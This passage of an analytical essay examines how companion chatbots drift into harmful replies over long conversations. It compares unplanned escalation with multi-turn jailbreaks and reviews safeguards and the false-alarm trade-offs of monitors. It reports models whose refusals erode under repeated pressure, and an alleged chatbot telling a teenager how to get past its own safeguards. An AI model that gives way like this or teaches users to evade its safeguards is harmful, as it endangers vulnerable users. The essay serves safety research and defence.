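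The cause of the decline is less clear. The simulated user's messages generally became safer as the conversations went on. After about 30 to 40 messages, the classifier rated roughly half or more of them safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that earlier requests and concessions were influencing the model. But a message that looks harmless to a classifier, such as a simple request to continue, can still pursue the same goal. Salmani and Lewis add that the increasingly adversarial conversation may have influenced how the classifier judged later replies.

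The study did not include a harmless conversation of the same length for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of persistence. None of the models had a companion persona, and few companion users would pursue a single request through fifty replies. The study is good evidence that repeated pressure can erode these models' refusals, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a couple of hours of affectionate role-play.

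### When intent is hard to read

A user's intent is often unclear even to someone who can read the whole message. In its tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic puts such messages, including fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress, in a separate group. A long conversation gives more evidence of intent, but the intent may change along the way.

The Australian man who repeatedly started sexual conversations knew that he was testing limits, but he described no particular end point. When a character refuses, someone who is only curious about where the limit is has found out, and is more likely to try a different limit next. Someone attempting a jailbreak still wants the content, and is more likely to reword the same request.

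By this standard, boundary testing isn't a jailbreak. It may still put a model under much the same pressure as the simulated user did in the long test, so the character may give way for the same reasons.

An intention to get around safety filters can form partway through a conversation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His father told the US Senate that the family had believed it was a study tool (Raine, 2025). They sued OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company said Adam had deliberately worked around the safety filters by disguising his intentions. His family disputes this account.

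Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI's filing, ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Having suicidal thoughts for years is different from planning to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and the number of times ChatGPT directed him to help doesn't show when, if ever, he formed such a plan.

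The family's complaint alleges that the chatbot told Adam how to get an answer it would otherwise withhold, according to the Taipei Times (2025). This could be true even if Adam also tried to get past the safeguards. If the chatbot's suggestion came first, his attempts arose partly from the conversation. Reading the full log in order could show whether it did.

The complaint also says ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. This doesn't show who led the escalation, because a message that refers someone to a suicide hotline may count the same as one that encourages them.

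Classifying parts of such a conversation separately would be more accurate than classifying the whole. Unplanned escalation becomes deliberate when the user starts seeking something specific that the chatbot has refused. Even then, the user is the person in danger, so a suicidal teenager who evades a safeguard on purpose should not be treated as an attacker.

If someone other than the user wrote the character to escalate, the case is neither unplanned escalation nor a jailbreak by the user. The role-play may still cross a line the user didn't want crossed, as in unplanned escalation.

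It may be hard to tell whether a character's creator planned the escalation. A description that tells the character to become violent after a month contains a plan, while one that calls him "possessive" only makes some outcomes more likely. A researcher could run the character with many different simulated users who don't push for anything. If nearly all the conversations reach the same severe ending, the description is probably responsible, and the service should change or remove the character. If only a few do, the outcome depends much more on the user and the model.

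A person in crisis may repeat a request after a chatbot refuses it, or may reject the chatbot's offer of help and keep talking. Either way, the conversation contains the repeated attempts that normally suggest a jailbreak.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. Each conversation began with the user disclosing suicidal thoughts. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example by writing that they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. After up to ten such refusals, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

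The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

The chatbots that stopped sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support (ρ = −0.80). When a user declined help, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety. But a companion that kept replying this way could gradually replace the help the user had refused, even though nobody planned it and each reply sounded kind.

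Repeating the recommendation isn't enough either. The models asked what was stopping the user from seeking outside help in only 2.0% of the replies that urged it. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in just 0.7% of its replies, though it recommended help most persistently. Nepal and colleagues don't know how persistent a chatbot should be. They tested the models without a persona or any other standing instruction, so companion apps may behave differently.

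### One problem or two

The best argument for treating jailbreaks and unplanned escalation as one problem is that both depend on a model judging a new message by the conversation before it. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to represent the final harmful reply internally as more benign when more turns of a gradual jailbreak came before it. If an unplanned conversation has the same effect, training a model to rely less on the earlier conversation should help with both.

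Lu and colleagues' tests of activation capping support the idea that unplanned escalation and deliberate jailbreaks involve a shared weakness, but the evidence is uneven because they tested far more jailbreak prompts than drifting conversations. The similar failure rates under fixed and targeted pressure also fit this idea, although a program planned both kinds of pressure.

One reason unplanned escalation needs different defences is that it involves no hostile intent for a detector to find. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), for example, tests a jailbreak detector on attacks from a collection of 537 conversations and compares them mainly with 2,000 real chat logs that serve as the harmless examples. Any unplanned escalation in those logs would count as harmless, so flagging it would be scored as a false alarm.

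The test also uses only the user's messages. That makes some sense for an attack, where the user has to steer the conversation. But the test would be useless for the conversation in which the *Star Wars* character suggested stopping medication, because the character wrote all the dangerous messages.

A service also has to respond differently to the two cases after it detects a problem. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes how these models could end a conversation when a user persisted with harmful requests or abuse after several failed attempts at redirection. Anthropic told the models not to do this when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. It developed the feature mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, but the exception is just as sensible for safety, because ending the chat denies an attacker the content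 but could leave someone in crisis alone.

Unplanned escalation and deliberate multi-turn jailbreaks are therefore best treated as separate problems for the service that come from the same weakness in the model. Better training could reduce both. Detection and response should depend on what is happening to the user, because evidence of a plan may be absent, misleading or irrelevant.

If planned jailbreaks and unplanned escalation result from the same weakness, models that resist planned attacks well should also be less likely to escalate with ordinary users. Researchers could test this by ranking a dozen models on each and comparing the rankings, but they can't do so properly until they have a good measure of unplanned escalation.

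### The missing experiment

Much of the evidence for drift comes from tests in which simulated users were told to push the model, including those by Weilnhammer and colleagues. CompanionSafe even told its simulated user which harmful behaviour to bring out. These tests show what a model may do when a user steers it towards harmful behaviour, but not how often ordinary conversations lead to that behaviour.

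Using several simulators, as Lu and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because simulators that agree may share the same faults. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and finds that most behave like one another but very differently from real people.

Simulated users can also make chatbots look better than they do with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that chatbots completed 63.6% of practical tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, because the simulated users were more cooperative. A simulation may exaggerate the danger if the simulated user is told to push, or hide it if the simulated user is told to behave normally.

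An experiment could measure both effects with four groups, two of people and two of simulated users. In each pair, one group would chat freely and the other would try to get a particular kind of content that the model normally refuses. All four would talk to the same companion characters on the same model for several weeks, on a platform that saved every message, including discarded replies.

Comparing people told to push for escalation with people chatting freely would show how much difference a deliberate goal makes. Comparing the people chatting freely with simulated users doing the same would show whether a program can stand in for an ordinary user. Lu and colleagues call for a human version of their test, and Salmani and Lewis suggest human adversaries, but the most important group to study here is people who have not been told to push.

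In a study comparing unplanned escalation with deliberate jailbreaks, readers who didn't know which group a conversation came from would rate how severe it became and who took each step in the escalation. The researchers would also repeat the final request to the same character in a new chat. To learn what participants intended, they could ask half of them before each session and the other half only at the end of the study, since asking beforehand might suggest an intention participants didn't already have.

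The study would have to be fairly large. If one conversation in 100 escalated without a plan, researchers would need about 300 independent conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At a rate of one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. The Australian study had at most 714 daily chats, so a one-in-100 event would be almost certain to appear, but a one-in-1,000 event would have only about an even chance. Chats by the same person tend to be alike, so researchers would need even more conversations in practice.

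Researchers would need trained staff to watch for signs of crisis and would have to exclude people already at high risk. Their results would therefore probably understate the danger to the most vulnerable users. Donated logs and court records would remain the main evidence about those users.

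## Safeguards that judge the whole conversation

Companies can't wait for such a study before deciding how to protect people in long conversations. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, just after the *New York Times* reported the Raine family's lawsuit. The company acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI added that its classifiers had let some harmful content through because they rated it as less severe than it was.

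Detection is also useless if nobody acts on it. Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that the family's lawsuit alleges OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages in Adam Raine's chats for self-harm without intervening. If that is right, a filter that judged one message at a time detected the danger hundreds of times, but OpenAI lacked a system that added up the flags and responded to the total.

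### OpenAI's changes since August 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan to pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A month later, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that OpenAI's latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations the company had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. But the accompanying chart covers conversations in which the user asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm. Such requests are easier to recognise than a gradual drift towards the subject, so the figure is weak evidence about gradual escalation.

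The May 2026 update trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up. Later results show that such gains can partly disappear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests of two models released in August. Simulated users held long, difficult conversations with each model and adapted to its replies. The table shows the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules, calculated from the published scores for self-harm.

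| Model in ChatGPT | Replies that broke the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 8.9% |

The rate of bad replies to simulated users tripled between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the change statistically significant, but it saw no increase when it tried the new model with real users, and it is still investigating the difference. The simulated users may be harder to handle than real ones. Or that trial may have included too few dangerous conversations to show a change, since OpenAI estimated in 2025 that only 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Either way, a company can't assume that a safeguard will work as well on its next model. Companion apps that change models without announcing it need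 to repeat their tests each time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that is closer to gradual escalation. It uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent usually becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. Astra, released in September, did significantly better than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless requests. The drop in refusals matters because a model could pass the test by treating every user as a risk.

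The test doesn't cover a character that becomes sexual or controlling. OpenAI deals with that partly by training Astra not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, and not to take part in romantic role-play with anyone it believes is under 18.

### Training on whole dialogues

OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in enough detail for others to copy them. Hu and colleagues do for SaFeR-Steer, the method mentioned earlier that rewards a model for its average reply and its worst one. They trained two small versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that takes in images and text, in three stages:

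1. They took single questions about images, some harmful and some harmless, and had a language model spread each one over as many as ten turns.
2. One model played the user and another wrote careful answers. The researchers kept the dialogues in which every answer was safe and the answers were helpful on average, then trained the small model to imitate them.
3. A "tutor" model attacked the small model, adapted each new message to its last reply and scored the results. Training then favoured the dialogues that scored better than others with the same starting point.

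The most useful comparison changed only the training data. Before safety training, the smaller model passed 12.6% of the multi-turn tests. It passed 17.1% after Hu and colleagues trained it on single questions, using both imitation and rewards, and 55.5% when they used the same methods on whole dialogues. All three versions took the same test, so the length of the test conversations can't explain the difference.

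Another of their comparisons is less convincing. The larger model, trained with an existing single-question method, answered 82.5% of single questions safely but passed only 36.7% of the multi-turn tests. The researchers call this a collapse, but most of the drop could come from the model having more chances to fail, although the questions in the two tests also differed. The test dialogues average about six turns, and six independent replies, each with an 82.5% chance of being safe, would all be safe only 32% of the time (0.825⁶).

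Removing the imitation stage lowered the smaller model's pass rate the most, from 55.5% to 24.5%. Removing either the reward for the worst reply or the tutor's adaptive attacks lowered it to 51.1%. A companion company with little money could therefore start by collecting good examples of long conversations, which is cheaper than running an adaptive attacker.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two small models, on synthetic dialogues scored by an automated judge. Their training data also fits companions poorly, because its harmful dialogues disguise or spread out a harmful request, which teaches the model to withhold dangerous details. Maren's replies contained no such details. To train her differently, a developer would need a tutor that plays a lonely or angry user and a judge that can detect when the story has begun to affect a real person. Otherwise, the judge would give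 the duel its lowest score, and the reward would teach the model to write less exciting duels.

### Monitoring a conversation from outside

A monitor reads the conversation and raises an alarm, so a company can use one even if it rents its model from another developer. Deng and colleagues propose safeguards that adapt to when flagged content first appears and how long it continues. They also want companies to test models in companion roles before release, and to consider a new user's vulnerability as well as their age. They didn't test any of these ideas.

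Timing alone would be a poor guide, because a long battle scene and a character that keeps threatening the user both produce a long run of flags. To tell them apart, the monitor needs information about what was flagged and how the user is responding. An objection from the user is one of the clearest signals. About a fifth of the Replika complaints came from people who had shown discomfort, and a monitor could have checked for that without judging how severe the content was.

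Yu, Cao and colleagues showed real Character.AI excerpts to eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025). Parents tended to treat one mention of suicide or one flirtatious line as high risk. Experts looked for patterns, such as repeated mentions of self-harm or lasting dependence. Sewell Setzer's chats suggest that a monitor needs both approaches. Each of his plain statements about suicide deserved an immediate response, but his talk of coming home was alarming only to someone who remembered those statements.

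OpenAI's "safety summaries" are the best-documented attempt to keep such memories. When a chat contains signs of serious danger, a separate model writes a short factual note. ChatGPT can use the note in later chats for a limited time, and only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, though OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

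The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. Accuracy matters more for role-play, because if a note records a character's death wish as the user's own, ChatGPT may treat the user as suicidal in conversations unrelated to the story.

A system that relies on history can also react too late. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested the teenage version of ChatGPT that OpenAI announced in August 2026, using more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, but the parent accounts received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. ChatGPT also failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers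 thought necessary. A teenager who openly describes such a problem on the first day needs a response that day, so systems should monitor whole conversations in addition to checking single messages.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations it would produce these results:

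| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Catching more of the harmful conversations would hardly help. Even if a monitor caught all 100, only 4.8% of its alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% before half the alarms were correct. Monitoring a group in which harmful conversations are more common also helps. If one conversation in 100 were harmful, 32% of the original monitor's alarms would be correct. A company could therefore react more readily when a user has recently mentioned suicide than when a stranger starts a ghost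 story.

The 2% false-alarm rate applies to a whole conversation. If a monitor judged the conversation after every turn, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm each time, it would flag 64% of harmless 50-turn conversations at least once. The actual figure would be lower because real errors tend to repeat, but a company needs to know whether the rate it is offered is per conversation or per turn.

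Some people would also get many more false alarms than others. At the average rate, someone who chats once a day would expect about seven a year, while a fan of horror might get one every few days. This matters because OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and may pause the account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

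Waiting for flags in several chats before pausing an account protects most users from a mistaken pause. Under a hypothetical rule that pauses an account when the monitor flags at least three of its last ten chats, a user whose harmless chats each have a 2% chance of being flagged would be paused about 0.09% of the time. A horror fan whose harmless chats each have a 30% chance would be paused about 62% of the time. Repeated flags aren't independent evidence of a problem when the same taste in stories causes all of them. OpenAI hasn't published its rule or its error rates, so its system may do much better.

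Human reviewers could check the alarms, but reading long chats is slow. Yu and colleagues used excerpts partly because some of their full conversations took up to 40 minutes to read. At 40 minutes each, the 2,093 alarms would take about 1,400 hours to review, or nearly 15 hours for each harmful conversation found. Reviewers also wouldn't always agree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether individual replies were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. A claim that a monitor catches 95% of harmful conversations therefore depends on whose judgement of harm the company used.

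### Interrupting or changing direction

The right response to an alarm depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is right, *B* the benefit of stepping into a harmful conversation and *C* the cost of disturbing a harmless one. Stepping in is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

With *p* at 4.5%, *B* has to be more than 21 times *C*. Saving a life easily meets that standard, but stopping an unwelcome flirtation may not if it also means cutting off a scene for 21 other people.

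A gentle change of direction disturbs a harmless conversation much less than a hard stop does. Suppose it does half as much good but causes only a twentieth of the disturbance. Then *B* needs to be only about twice *C*. The character might have the rival leave the tavern, or decline to mock the soldier for walking away, and a user who only wanted a war story might not notice.

The small effect of replacing one reply in SIM-VAIL is some evidence for acting early, though those simulated users weren't talking to companion personas.

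Asking the user a question can do more than changing the plot, because the answer is new evidence. In turn 5 of the conversation with Maren, the app could ask whether Daniel is someone the user knows and whether the user is thinking of hurting him. If worrying answers were 20 times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones, about half of the alarms followed by such an answer would be correct, which would make a firmer response much easier to justify.

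Yu and colleagues' participants likewise preferred "soft stops" to abrupt refusals, and they wanted prompts that encourage a young person to reflect. The experts wanted the app to involve adults only in a crisis, whereas the parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs and bullying. The study did not test any of these ideas on users.

### In character, out of character or starting again

A character can refuse without leaving the story, as GPT-4.1 usually did when participants in the Australian study made explicit requests. Refusing in character keeps the scene going and works well for limits on content. For example, a knight can decline to describe what happens in the bedroom.

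Refusing in character is a poor way to respond to a person in danger, because the user can take the refusal as part of the plot. The Daenerys character objected to suicide in character and then returned to the romance. Setzer would have found it harder to treat the message as fiction if the app had left the story, stated the concern and stayed out of the story until it was clear how he was. Nobody has compared the two approaches with companion users, so this judgement is based on one case and on what a user can infer from each kind of refusal.

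Passing the conversation to a safer model, as ChatGPT does, falls somewhere between the two. On a general assistant, the user may notice only a change of tone. On a companion app, the character could seem to have become a different person. An app that switches models should probably explain the switch to the user.

Break reminders are easier to add, and ChatGPT began showing them during long sessions in 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI as saying that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". OpenAI's October 2025 post lists the reminders but gives no separate result for them. A pause may let an angry user cool down, but it doesn't change the text the model receives when the user returns.

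Clearing the conversation removes the character's earlier threats or endearments, so they no longer serve as a precedent, but it also removes evidence that a user is in danger. It would be better to clear the memory selectively. After the conversation with Maren, the app would discard her view that Daniel deserved to suffer and keep a note that the user had talked about confronting a real colleague. Safety summaries can keep that kind of note, but OpenAI built them for ChatGPT, not for companion characters that are expected to remember personal details such as an anniversary.

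### What companies and researchers have tried on companions

Most of the evidence comes from general assistants or simulated users. The table covers only published work, and companion companies may have run tests they keep private.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Tested on a companion product? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on whole dialogues | Large gains for two small image-and-text models; gains in OpenAI's own tests | No |
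| Notes on danger carried between chats | Safer replies in OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT | No |
| Tracking when flags begin and how long they last | Proposed by Deng and colleagues | No |
| Replacing the first concerning reply | Slightly calmer later replies with simulated users | No |
| Activation capping | Safer replies when researchers replayed conversations on open models | No |
| Refusing in character | Used with 102 people, but with no comparison group | Only on a research platform modelled on one |
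| Soft stops and reflective prompts | Proposed by parents and experts | No |
| Break reminders | In use on ChatGPT, with no separate result | No |
| Restricting erotic role-play for everyone | Complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour fell on Replika | Yes, without a controlled comparison |

Replika's restriction on erotic role-play, the only safeguard with results from a commercial companion, is a broad ban that doesn't judge conversations. It looks better supported than the more careful methods only because nobody has published a trial of those methods on a companion app. The Replika study counted complaints about harassment, so it can't show how many users were unhappy to lose erotic role-play they had wanted.

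A company could run a trial without much difficulty. It could randomly assign adult users to the existing filter or to a monitor that redirects a scene, then compare how often users object to a character's behaviour, how often they ask for help and how they feel a month later. Time spent in the app would be a bad measure of success, because a character that threatens to hurt itself when the user leaves might keep users there longer.

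### The dispute over dark and sexual fiction

Adults have ordinary reasons to write about murder, abuse and desire, and many Character.AI users already complain that filters spoil their scenes. Monitoring whole conversations could spoil more of them, since nearly every horror story grows more severe as it goes on.

Some new limits apply to fiction whatever its purpose. OpenAI plans to give less detail about past mass attacks regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A novelist reconstructing such an attack would get the same restricted answer as someone planning one. That restriction may be reasonable if it keeps practical details from an attacker. The same rule would be much harder to defend for a made-up duel, which teaches nobody how to carry out an attack.

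For most dark fiction, a better rule is to look for a connection to real life. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional or historical talk of violence from talk that may be dangerous. Under such a rule, Maren could kill Osric as gruesomely as the user liked, and the app would step in once the quarrel was about Daniel. For sexual role-play between adults, the test should instead be whether the user still wants it. Even though users are free to write erotica, the character should stop when they say stop.

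But an app can recognise a connection to real life only by reading more of what people write, so the rule that protects fiction reduces their privacy. Users tell companions things they would tell nobody else. With 21 false alarms for each correct one, human reviewers would mostly be reading the private fantasies of people who had done nothing dangerous. Stored chats can also pass to new owners. Harrison Dupré reported that Character.AI, which announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, prepared to sell its users' data.

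In 2025, OpenAI had human reviewers look at chats in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others, and they could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. A companion company could reduce the intrusion further by having software do the routine monitoring, deleting the software's notes after a few weeks, and sending a chat to a person only when someone seemed to be in immediate danger. Users would still have to trust the company to follow these rules.

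The case for stricter limits is much stronger for minors, who may not recognise grooming or manipulation. OpenAI's rules for under-18s ban first-person sexual or violent role-play even when it isn't graphic. The ban on sexual role-play seems right. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play. But read literally, the ban on violence would stop a 17-year-old from role-playing a duel in a tavern, which is milder than much of what teenagers read at school.

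These rules also depend on knowing who is a minor. The testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged the stated age, but over many days the accounts never switched to the teenage version. Until age checks improve, a service needs some protections that work for everyone, including responding reliably when a user says "stop" or talks about suicide.

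A companion that suddenly turns cold can itself distress users, as refusals did for some participants in the Australian study. A company shouldn't keep a dangerous character running just to avoid upsetting users, but it can warn them before a change, explain the change outside the character's voice and avoid making the character reject them. A line such as "I can't continue this scene, but I'm glad to keep talking" probably hurts less than silence.

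One objection to better monitoring is that some users will move to an app with fewer limits. Communities for uncensored chat already exist, but it isn't known how many people would move. The objection is weakest for children and users in crisis, because a company is still responsible for protecting its own users even if a worse app exists. It is stronger against broad bans on adult fiction, which could send harmless writers to services that do nothing when a story turns into a real emergency.

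Other users may stay and learn what not to mention. *Refusal-only safety may push acute-risk users into private escalation* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, argues this about people who disclose thoughts of self-harm and receive only prohibitions and standard crisis messages. The post offers reasoning but no data, yet it gives companies a good reason to measure what users do after a safeguard acts, because alarms would fall whether people were safer or had stopped telling the truth.
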